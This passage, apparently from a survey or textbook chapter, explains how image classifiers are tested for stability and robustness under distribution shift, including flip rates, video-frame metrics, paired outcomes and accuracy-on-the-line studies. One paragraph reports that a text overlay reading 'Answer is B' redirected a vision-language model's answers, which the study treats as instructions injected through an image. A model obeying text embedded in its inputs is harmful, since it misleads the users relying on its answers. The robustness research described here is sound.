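Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P by turning each ImageNet test photograph into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, each starting with the clean photograph. In eight of the sequences, every later frame slightly alters the one before. The picture may slide sideways one pixel at a time, rotate, tilt, change in size or brightness, or gain snow, motion blur or zoom blur. The other two sequences add faint noise to the clean photograph, with new noise in every frame.

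The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels:

flip probability = (neighbouring pairs with different labels) / (all neighbouring pairs)

Noisy frames have no natural order, so evaluators compare each one with the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. The two rules can give very different results for the same predicted labels.

| Labels of six frames | Changes from the previous frame | Differences from the first frame |
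|---|---|---|
| cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, dog | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| cat, dog, cat, dog, cat, dog | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

ResNet-18, a small network, had a flip probability of 15.6% on the sequences in which the picture changes size, or nearly five label changes over 30 steps.

As with mean corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's flip probability on each perturbation by AlexNet's, then average the ten ratios to get the mean flip rate. Other researchers use "flip rate" for the plain share of answers that change, which makes published figures easy to confuse. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training techniques, averages the flip probabilities without dividing by AlexNet's and negates the result so that higher is better. If a model changes its label on 6% of pairs and AlexNet on 20%, Hendrycks and Dietterich would report 30% and *RobustART* would report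 −6%.

In the 2019 results, a ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0% and the larger ResNeXt-101 had 43.2%. Later models are more stable. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a large Transformer called VOLO-D5 had the lowest mean flip rate of the models trained only on ImageNet, at 19.5%.

Greater accuracy on corrupted images does not guarantee greater stability. Adding batch normalization to VGG-19, an older convolutional network, lowered its mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its predicted labels less stable. VGG networks were sometimes more stable than ResNets, although they made more errors on corrupted images. But the larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models improved on both accuracy and stability, so there is no fixed trade-off between the two.

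When an app shows a model's five best guesses, all five should be stable. For this case, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up how many places each of the five classes moves between frames, ignoring movement beyond sixth place. Swapping the first two guesses scores 2, reversing all five scores 12, and replacing only the fifth scores 1. They again divide by AlexNet's score and average over the perturbations.

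Wang and colleagues' results show that models with similarly stable first guesses can differ widely in how much their lower-ranked guesses change. EdgeNeXt-B and MaxViT-L have similar mean flip rates, at 23.6% and 24.6%, but their top-five scores are 50.2% and 85.1% of AlexNet's, which means that MaxViT-L's lower-ranked guesses change much more.

### Neighbouring frames in real videos

ImageNet-P imitates camera movement with simple image operations, while *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) uses nearby frames from real videos. It introduces two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, the second built from YouTube videos. For each video, the test sets include one randomly chosen anchor frame and up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds of it.

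Frames can differ noticeably even within 0.3 seconds, for example if a dog turns its head away, so four expert reviewers checked 71,660 pairs, each consisting of an anchor frame and one neighbour. They rejected a pair if its label was wrong, if the position, background or blur changed a lot, or if only one frame showed a distinctive feature such as the dog's face. They looked at one pair at a time because people can miss large changes when they see many frames together. They then discussed all the doubtful and rejected pairs and kept a pair only if a strict majority found its frames similar.

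About 81% of the pairs passed, leaving 3,139 anchors, each typically with 20 similar neighbours. The YouTube collection listed only one object per frame, so the reviewers also added missing labels to 41% of the anchors they kept from it.

The metric for these sets is pm-k, where "pm" stands for "plus or minus". An anchor counts as correct only if the model correctly classifies it and the k frames on either side, excluding any that the reviewers removed. With k = 10, one error in 21 frames makes the anchor count as wrong. Accuracy on the anchors alone is pm-0.

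| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, pm-10 | YTBB-Robust, anchors | YTBB-Robust, pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |

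Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on video frames raised its accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors by 13 points, but the drop from pm-0 to pm-10 stayed at about 15 points. On YTBB-Robust, fine-tuning reduced the drop from 13.2 points to 9.4.

The abstract gives median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure looks too low. Shankar and colleagues list about 60 models for YTBB-Robust. Only two of them lost less than 10 points, and most lost between 13 and 17.

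Differences between the frames explain little of the drop. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the drop was 16.2 points on the unreviewed ImageNet-Vid frames and 14.6 after reviewers removed the dissimilar ones. Damage from video compression is another possible cause, but training on noisy, blurred or JPEG-compressed images didn't help much. The drop was smaller but still substantial when the researchers used one fixed neighbour per video, the one that the most models had misclassified, so choosing different frames to suit each model's weaknesses explains only part of it.

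The size of the drop depends on how strict pm-k is. Suppose a model classifies all the anchors in 100 videos correctly and makes 20 errors on their 2,000 neighbours. Its accuracy on the neighbours is 99%. If all 20 errors occur in one video, its pm-10 accuracy is also 99%, but if they occur in 20 different videos, it is 80%. Shankar and colleagues say this strictness is the main reason a similar study by Gu and colleagues found a loss of only about 3%. That study counted errors at one fixed distance from frames that a model had classified correctly. pm-k is the right measure for a system that acts on every frame, but a system that averages its predictions over a second of video can tolerate scattered errors.

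Unlike flip probability, pm-k needs correct labels and measures accuracy as well as stability. A model that calls the dog a cat in all 21 frames fails the metric, although its answer never changes. The labels in these sets are broad, so a change from beagle to dachshund isn't an error when the correct label is "dog".

### Adversarial training on video

Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial training, which is meant to make models less sensitive to small changes in an image, gave models positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness on neighbouring frames. They used accuracy on the anchors as the ordinary accuracy and pm-10 as the shifted accuracy. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Relative robustness for ResNet-50s averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

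Adversarial training made the ResNeXt-101 in the table more consistent than its accuracy would suggest, but it lowered accuracy so much that fewer videos were right from beginning to end. The adversarially trained model got 54.3% of the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors right. Two ordinary networks with similar anchor accuracy, SqueezeNet and VGG-11, scored 49.8% and 57.3% on the anchors and 31.7% and 41.3% on pm-10. A straight line between them predicts about 37.5% on pm-10 for a model at 54.3%, and the adversarially trained model scored 40.8%, about three points higher. An ordinary ResNeXt-101 scored 73.3% on the anchors and 57.2% on pm-10.

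One model, EfficientNet-L2, avoided this trade-off. It learned partly from 300 million extra images, using the NoisyStudent method, and combined high accuracy with an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

### Five possible outcomes for a pair

Accuracy can stay nearly the same after a change even if many individual answers differ. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the answers for each picture before and after the change and distinguishes five outcomes. The shares in this table are invented.

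| Outcome | Before the change | After the change | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | Right | Wrong | 12% |
| Correction (r) | Wrong | Right | 10% |
| Persistent error (s) | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 6% |
| Changed error (w) | Wrong | Another wrong answer | 4% |
| Retained correct (k) | Right | Right | 68% |

The usual summary figures follow from these shares:

- Accuracy before the change is h + k = 80%.
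- Accuracy after the change is r + k = 78%.
- The loss of accuracy is h − r = 2 points.
- The share of answers that change is h + r + w = 26%.

Although accuracy fell only slightly, 12 of the model's 80 correct answers, or 15%, became wrong. If the change is a slightly different camera angle, a user who takes a second photograph will get a different answer about one time in four.

Even the two accuracy figures and the share of changed answers don't determine how many flips were harmful. If accuracy falls from 80% to 78% and 26% of answers change, the share of harmful flips, h, can be anywhere from 6% to 14%. When h is 6%, r is 4%, w is 16%, s is 0% and k is 74%. When h is 14%, r is 12%, w is 0%, s is 8% and k is 66%. One more count, such as the number of pictures classified correctly both times, is enough to calculate the other four.

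### Flips that cancel out

Real tests can also produce many flips with little change in accuracy. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that locate elements such as buttons and text fields on a screenshot of a web page. It compared each model's answers on the original page with its answers on two changed versions, one restyled with its buttons shuffled and the other zoomed out to 70%. Each model answered 390 items with two kinds of instruction, with and without written reasoning, which makes 4,680 comparisons across the three models for each change.

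| Change to the page | Answers that flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 698 (14.9%) | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| 70% zoom | 726 (15.5%) | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |

Zooming out and changing the style flipped about the same number of answers, but only zooming out was clearly harmful. The researchers tested each of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning separately. The loss from zooming out was statistically significant in nine combinations and the loss from the new style in one, so they judged the new style's net effect to be indistinguishable from zero.

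A small harmful effect is still possible. A simple test on the pooled counts for the new style would give a p-value of about 0.03, just under the usual threshold for significance. But that test is unreliable because the same 390 items appear 12 times, so the answers aren't independent.

In these results, a flip is a change between hitting and missing the target, so it covers h and r but not w. A model that first clicks on the wrong menu and then on the wrong search box has changed its answer, but this doesn't count as a flip. The share of changed answers is therefore probably higher than 15%.

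Flips were also more common on harder instructions. After the style change, the three models flipped on 9% to 11% of instructions that named the target directly and on 19% to 22% of those that described its position, such as "the button above the email field". The models were much less accurate on the position instructions, getting 35% to 66% right on the original pages.

### One flip among many attempts

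In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Their main example is Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, answering multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench test. They shifted, cropped, resized and rotated the pictures or placed text on them. Only 7.9% of the individual alterations changed the model's answer, but 37.6% of the pictures had at least one alteration that changed it.

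The second figure grows with the number of attempts, just as pm-k becomes stricter with more frames. If every attempt had an independent 7.9% chance of causing a flip, six attempts would affect 39% of the pictures. But some pictures are much more fragile than others, so the share grows more slowly. The share of pictures with any flip can be compared across papers only if the changes and the number of attempts were the same.

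The 37.6% also includes flips caused by a hardly harmless change, an overlay that displayed text such as "Answer is B" on the picture. This overlay flipped the answer in 19.2% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box, so most of its effect came from what the text said. Wani and colleagues regard it as an attempt to give the model instructions through the picture. Padding and cropping alone caused a flip in 16.9% of the pictures, so the total would be at least that high without any overlays.

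As with the restyled web pages, the flips went in both directions. Shifting the pictures turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. The misleading overlays corrected more answers than they made wrong, 881 against 685, because of the test's design. An overlay never named the answer the model had already chosen, so when the model was wrong, the overlay sometimes named the right answer.

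Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but at least as sensitive to the changes. In the 2019 ImageNet-P results, by contrast, larger versions of the same networks were more stable. The tasks and the changes differ too much to say whether vision-language models are an exception.

### Changes in probability

Flip counts don't register a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 if the label stays the same. Measures based on probability do, but they also depend on the model's temperature. Suppose a small change to the input reduces the gap between a two-class model's logits from 1 to 0.5. The model's confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.62, or by 11 points. At a temperature of 2, the same change lowers its confidence from 0.62 to 0.56, or by 6 points. The model now looks almost twice as stable, although its flip probability is the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich left probabilities out of their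 metrics because models differ in calibration.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measure both kinds of stability for each picture. They apply six mild changes: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of changes that leave the label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in confidence. If confidence starts at 0.90 and the six changes move it to 0.88, 0.90, 0.60, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.87, the deviation is 0.10. If only one of the six flips the label, label stability is 5/6, or 0.83.

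Confidence deviation compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes. A switch from cat at 0.7 to dog at 0.7 therefore counts as no deviation. Tracking the probability of the original class would detect the change, because the probability of cat must have fallen to 0.3 or less.

Changes in confidence matter in practice when a system answers only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Wei and colleagues give an example with two pictures and a threshold of 0.8. Before the change, the model classifies both correctly, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, so the system answers only the first. After the change, the model classifies one picture correctly with confidence 0.6 and the other wrongly with confidence 0.8.

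This can happen in two ways. The system may still be right on the first picture but now wrong on the second, which it used to get right, or it may still be right on the second but now wrong on the first. The five outcomes are the same in both cases, with one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, so evaluators who want to tell the cases apart have to keep the records for each picture. Wei and colleagues also use such records to choose pictures for physical tests.

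Wani and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of each picture before and after a change. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In one measurement, it was about 0.99 for shifted pictures and 0.87 for those with misleading text. Many answers stayed the same even though the representation changed. This may be a sign that a slightly stronger change would flip them, but an internal change that never affects the output does not harm users.

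### Do flips reveal more than confidence?

Checking stability takes extra computation because the model has to classify several versions of each picture. Kalita and Singh asked whether the checks help detect errors, or whether the model's original confidence already contains the same information.

Their argument begins with the margin, the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the margin is 1.0. The answer can change to dog only if cat's logit falls and dog's rises by a total of at least 1.0. If cat loses 0.5 and dog gains 0.5, the overall displacement of the logits is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. No smaller displacement can cause a flip. In general,

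a flip requires: margin ≤ √2 × displacement

The margin is known before anyone alters the picture, so a flip can add information about whether the answer is right only if wrong answers tend to have larger displacements than right answers with the same margin. On unaltered test data, they hardly did. Kalita and Singh measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error is ranked as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer. Among answers with similar margins, displacement had an AUROC of 0.515, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

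A score that combined label stability with confidence deviation was, on average, worse at detecting errors than confidence alone in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. With a fixed budget, the model's confidence is the better way to pick out doubtful images from familiar data for a person to check.

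Stability was more useful when confidence was misleading. On small photographs with added noise, the combined score detected errors better than the margin did. This advantage did not extend to kinds of shift that the researchers had not used to fit the detector.

The combined score's clearest gain was in recognising adversarial attacks. It separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means the model was usually more confident about the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the stability check can design images that pass it, though far fewer of those attacks succeed.

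The link between margins and flips also allows a test that takes less computation, because new pictures don't have to be altered. Suppose a developer alters 99 unlabelled pictures in the six ways, records √2 times the largest displacement for each picture, and uses the 95th smallest of these values as a threshold. For a new picture of the same kind, there is at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and that one of the six changes would still flip its label. This guarantee held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs, but it assumes that new pictures resemble the first 99, so it can fail under a distribution shift.

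Neither flips nor the threshold can detect an error that the model repeats every time. On a set of retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found many wrong answers that stayed the same under all the mild changes, even in models trained on that kind of scan. Label shift between the training and test data was part of the reason, and correcting for it closed about 40% of the gap between the models' consistency and their accuracy.

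## Do the different measurements tell you different things?

Testing a model on dozens of shifted datasets takes labelled data and computing time. On several well-known shifted datasets, accuracy tracks accuracy on the ordinary test set so closely that researchers could nearly rank models by the ordinary test score alone. Calibration and accuracy under many other shifts don't track it as closely.

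### Accuracy on the line

In theory, two models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely on shifted data. The classical results guarantee only that a model's ordinary and shifted accuracies differ by no more than some distance between the two data distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the shifted data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter pattern. They trained models of different designs, sizes and settings on the same data, then plotted each model's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. The study covered more than 3,000 models, including both deep networks and older methods such as random forests. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line on the probit scale, which stretches both ends of the accuracy range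 much as the logit does.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (a re-collection) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (the same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects in other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
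| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam camera traps, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The last result is much weaker than the others. Its R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, so it hardly belongs on Miller and colleagues' list of precise trends.

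Longer training, more training data and different settings moved CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it. Even networks trained on 1% of the training images stayed on it. Taori and colleagues had similarly found on ImageNetV2 that cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness, the distance from the line, unchanged.

Models lose accuracy on shifted data even when the fit is close. The lines run below the diagonal of equal accuracy, and their slope and height differ from shift to shift. Predicting a model's accuracy on a shifted set from its ordinary accuracy therefore requires results from several other models on that set. Once those results are available, if the fit is close, testing one more model of the same kind on that set adds little to the ranking.

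### Why the points might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple artificial case. Each picture consists of many numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Within a class, the numbers scatter around an average with the same spread in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the numbers with fixed weights and checks the sign of the total. It is right with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance from the class average to the classifier's boundary, divided by the spread.

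The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the averages in a random direction, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this hardly matters. The shift therefore turns s into about (α/γ)s, and

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The ratio α/γ is the same for every classifier, so they all lie on one line on the probit scale. With a ratio of 0.7, ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% become 72%, 82% and 95%.

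Photographs don't scatter like this, and deep networks aren't linear, so the argument shows how a line can arise but doesn't explain why one arises on ImageNet. It does predict that the line will disappear when the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size.

Suppose one classifier relies on a strong feature, with a distance of 3 and a spread of 3, and another relies on a faint feature, with a distance of 0.3 and a spread of 0.3. Both have s = 1, so they have the same ordinary accuracy. Adding noise with a spread of 1 in every direction sharply lowers the accuracy of the classifier that uses the faint feature and barely affects the other. Noise in proportion to the natural spread affects both equally.

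| | Ordinary accuracy | With equal noise | With proportional noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the strong feature | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Relies on the faint feature | 84% | 61% | 76% |

Miller and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added Gaussian noise with the same strength in every direction, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that it varied most where the photographs did, R² rose to 0.93. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because the theory predicted which noise would weaken the linear relationship. Some things remain unexplained, such as why corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, which Miller and colleagues say they don't know.

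### When the line moves or disappears

Pretraining on other data can put models on a different line. In the artificial case, the extra data may contain information about the direction of the shift, in which case the direction is no longer random relative to the classifier.

In practice the effect depended on the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW scored higher on both test sets but stayed on the old line. On iWildCam they formed a new line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with iWildCam's new camera traps but not with FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

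Networks trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 without training on it also departed from the linear trend, and their accuracy was closer to equal on the original and re-collected photographs. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10's peculiarities. These networks still did somewhat worse on the re-collected photographs, which suggests that those photographs are also harder for current models.

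The clearest exception is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the spread. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the slides, reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

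One possible cause is that patches of tissue from the same slide look alike, so a large test set contains few independent cases. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a small number of images. Accuracy under shift then varied much more from model to model. Doing the same to the training set had a far smaller effect.

### Equal on the ordinary test, unequal under shift

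Camelyon17 is a case of underspecification, a term from a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. A task is underspecified when many models fit the training data and do equally well on the ordinary test set but behave differently elsewhere. If the tumour slides from the training hospitals happen to be darker than the tumour-free ones, a model can learn the shape of the cells, the darkness of the stain or a mixture. Models of each kind might reach 95% on the ordinary test, so only a shifted test would separate them. Which kind the developers get could depend on the random start of the training run.

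Newer networks show a milder version of this. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 Vision Transformer designs, 1,000 from each of three size groups. Within a group, the accuracy gap between the best and worst designs was 0.6 to 2.3 points on ordinary ImageNet. On shifted data, the gap averaged 3.8 points and reached 11.85. The designs with the best ordinary accuracy for their size were generally not the best under shift, and Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy "might not be a very good indicator" of accuracy on shifted data.

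This conflicts less with the straight lines than it seems, because a correlation depends on how widely the models' accuracy varies. Suppose shifted accuracy equals ordinary accuracy minus ten points, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of one point. If ordinary accuracy is spread evenly over 30 points, R² is 0.99. If it is spread evenly over two points, R² is 0.25, although the line and the scatter are the same. Miller and colleagues compared everything from random forests to modern networks, whereas Ho and colleagues compared closely related models. Choosing between five good models is more like Ho and colleagues' comparison, so there is more reason to run the shifted tests.

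The range across 1,000 designs also makes the differences look large, because it depends on the two most extreme designs. But not all of the difference is luck, since designs that describe each piece of the picture with more numbers were generally more accurate under shift.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in transfer learning rather than robustness, since it fitted a new final layer to each network and tested it on entirely new classes. Networks with almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed markedly on the new classes. Those whose internal representations of each class varied in only a few directions tended to do worse, and the number of directions predicted performance on the new classes better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did.

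### How much do the extra columns add?

Djolonga and colleagues asked whether robustness metrics help tell models apart once ImageNet accuracy is known. They sorted their 39 models into 12 groups by design and training method. They used a simple classifier to predict a model's group, first from ImageNet accuracy alone and then from ImageNet accuracy plus one or two of the other metrics.

Even the most useful metrics, which came from video or from datasets not derived from ImageNet, improved the guesses only slightly. The models also ranked in much the same order on every metric.

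Twelve groups of about three models each is a small sample, and Djolonga and colleagues caution that other models might give different results. The test also only measures whether a metric can identify a model's group. A metric that can't do this could still help someone choosing a model to find the best one within a group.

Djolonga and colleagues also compared the robustness scores with accuracy on the 19 new tasks in their transfer experiments. The average robustness score correlated at 0.73 with average accuracy on these tasks, no more strongly than ImageNet accuracy did. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12.

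Taori and colleagues asked whether models with effective robustness to synthetic changes also had it on ImageNetV2. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

The true relationship may be a little stronger, because measurement noise weakens any correlation. But noise doesn't explain why, for example, DeepAugment with AugMix helped greatly under corruption but hardly at all on ImageNetV2.

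Averaging over many corruptions can also hide the result of a single useful test. Accuracy on brightened or blurred pictures predicted robustness to natural dataset shifts better than most other synthetic tests, and adversarial robustness was the best synthetic predictor of consistency across video frames. No synthetic test predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Training on brightened or blurred pictures also didn't give models much effective robustness on new datasets, so training on the kind of images used in a predictive test doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

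### A test on 172 pairs of datasets

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a much wider range of data. They fine-tuned networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, on 36 datasets from ten tasks. They varied the augmentation, the learning rate, the length of training, the number of examples and whether they updated the whole network or only its last layer. They then tested the resulting networks, more than 31,000 in all, on other datasets from the same task.

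Each combination of a training dataset and a shifted one is a pair, and there were 172. Wenzel and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for each pair and found four typical patterns:

- **Rising line:** networks with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy.
- **Vertical line:** ordinary accuracy is nearly the same for all networks, usually close to 100%, but shifted accuracy varies widely. This is underspecification.
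- **Horizontal line:** every network does very badly on the shifted data, whatever its ordinary accuracy.
- **Cloud:** the two accuracies have hardly any relationship.

The pattern depended mostly on the task.

| Task | Pairs | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (simulated car interiors) | 90 | Vertical line |
| DomainNet (photographs, sketches, clip art and others) | 30 | Rising line |
| OfficeHome (objects as photographs, art and clip art) | 12 | Rising line |
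| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 12 | Rising or vertical line |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 12 | Rising or vertical line |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps, one location each) | 12 | Horizontal line or cloud |
| FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 (from WILDS) | 3 | Rising line |
| Camelyon17 (from WILDS) | 1 | Vertical line |

Terra Incognita and iWildCam both contain camera-trap pictures but gave different patterns, perhaps because their training data differ in variety. A network trained on pictures from only one location can memorize the background, but iWildCam's training pictures come from many locations.

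A vertical line could mean that the ordinary test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this, because the same networks should then do best on every shifted set, but their order looked largely random from pair to pair. However, they trained each configuration only once, so some of that randomness may come from variation between training runs.

They never found that accuracy on shifted data tended to fall as ordinary accuracy rose, so they still advise developers to aim for high ordinary accuracy.

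### Four factors behind sixteen scores

Wenzel and colleagues recorded six measurements for each network: error rate, negative log-likelihood (NLL), expected calibration error (ECE), error under adversarial attacks of two strengths, and demographic disparity. Demographic disparity compares a network's predictions across groups of pictures. The datasets don't label these groups, so an algorithm infers them. Each network has 16 scores, because they took all six measurements on the ordinary and shifted test sets but left out the two adversarial ones on the corrupted test sets.

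Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce all the scores. It approximates each score as a weighted sum,

score ≈ λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄

where the factors f differ between networks and the weights λ differ between scores. The researchers kept four factors, and each has a fairly clear meaning:

- general accuracy, which affects error rate, NLL and adversarial error on every kind of data
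- a factor that appears only in scores on shifted data
- calibration error
- demographic disparity

In this analysis, scores on corrupted images resembled scores on ordinary images much more than scores on naturally shifted ones. ImageNet-C and similar datasets can therefore add many scores to a benchmark without adding much information about natural shifts.

Correlations between the scores support the same conclusion. Wenzel and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the networks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. They calculated it within each pair and then averaged the results, giving each task equal weight. Pooling the pairs would have been misleading, because differences in their difficulty can by themselves produce a trend that exists in none of them.

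Ordinary error was the best single predictor of shifted error among the scores from ordinary or corrupted data, with an average correlation of about 0.49. Error on corrupted pictures came close, at 0.44, but its correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed what ordinary error already explained. Even ordinary error leaves much of the variation in shifted error unexplained, since 0.49 is far below the near-perfect fits on ImageNetV2.

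Accuracy on *other* shifted datasets from the same task was the best predictor, and it remained informative after the adjustment for ordinary accuracy. For example, one can predict how networks trained on photographs would rank on sketches by averaging each network's accuracy on paintings and cartoons. This predictor was available only for the six tasks with several shifted datasets. Together with Djolonga and colleagues' result, this finding suggests that a grid gains most from rows of real data from new sources.

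Once the researchers knew a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on the standard ImageNet shifts added little information about how well it handled shifts in the other tasks.

### Calibration carries over worst

Calibration on ordinary data poorly predicted calibration on shifted data. Of the measurements Wenzel and colleagues compared, expected calibration error (ECE) had the weakest correlation between its values on ordinary and shifted data, and adversarial error had the strongest.

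Corrupted images helped predict calibration on shifted data, but not accuracy. ECE on corrupted images predicted ECE on shifted data clearly better than ordinary ECE did, though ECE on other real shifted data predicted it better still. This gives some support to methods that use corrupted images to choose a temperature, such as Salvador and colleagues' method.

Ordinary calibration couldn't predict shifted accuracy either, although its average correlation combines opposite results. Better-calibrated networks tended to be more accurate on shifted pictures in Terra Incognita but less accurate on those in FMoW. An average near zero can therefore mean either that two measurements are unrelated on every dataset or that strong relationships in opposite directions cancel out.

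### A regularity, or a product of the chosen datasets?

The two studies largely agree where they used the same data. Miller and colleagues and Wenzel and colleagues both found a trend on FMoW and iWildCam and none on Camelyon17. They disagree about what is typical. Miller and colleagues emphasise how many shifts follow a line, while Wenzel and colleagues call the rising line a special case.

How often the line rises depends on whether one counts tasks or dataset pairs. Of Wenzel and colleagues' ten tasks, five usually show a rising line and two more sometimes do. The share is lower among their 172 pairs, between roughly a quarter and two fifths, because 90 of the pairs come from simulated car interiors. Miller and colleagues' selection is no more neutral, since six of the ten pairs in their main summary start from CIFAR-10. Nobody has a list of all real shifts from which to draw a fair sample.

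*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases that Wenzel and colleagues never saw, in which accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises. In those cases a model has to give up some ordinary accuracy to do well on shifted data. Teney and colleagues argue that researchers often miss this because they use ordinary accuracy to decide which models to study. If someone trains 100 models and keeps only the ten with the best ordinary accuracy, they will discard the models that made this trade.

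The objection applies to some extent to Wenzel and colleagues, who chose four combinations of learning rate and training length after a first round of tests, partly to include the best performers. It applies less to Miller and colleagues, who plotted models of all qualities, including half-trained ones. But nearly all of their models came from ordinary training, which does not reward giving up ordinary accuracy for anything else. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture about lines to models trained this way, and say that not all shifts follow a line. Wenzel and colleagues also accept that falling lines may exist, but expect them to be uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial.

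ColoredMNIST, an artificial example, shows how much the choice of data matters. It consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version in which the clue is right 90% of the time in one dataset, 80% in another and 10% in a third. A model that used only colour would score about the same percentages.

Adding a fourth dataset with a mostly correct clue did not stop standard training methods from failing badly on the reversed dataset. When the fourth dataset had a mostly wrong clue instead, the worst result was much closer to the typical one. Without any reversed dataset, ordinary and shifted accuracy would have risen together, and the benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

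An upward trend across a whole test set can hide a downward trend in part of it. In a hypothetical example, the background is a misleading clue in 10% of the shifted pictures.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted, usual background (90%) | Shifted, misleading background (10%) | Shifted, all pictures |
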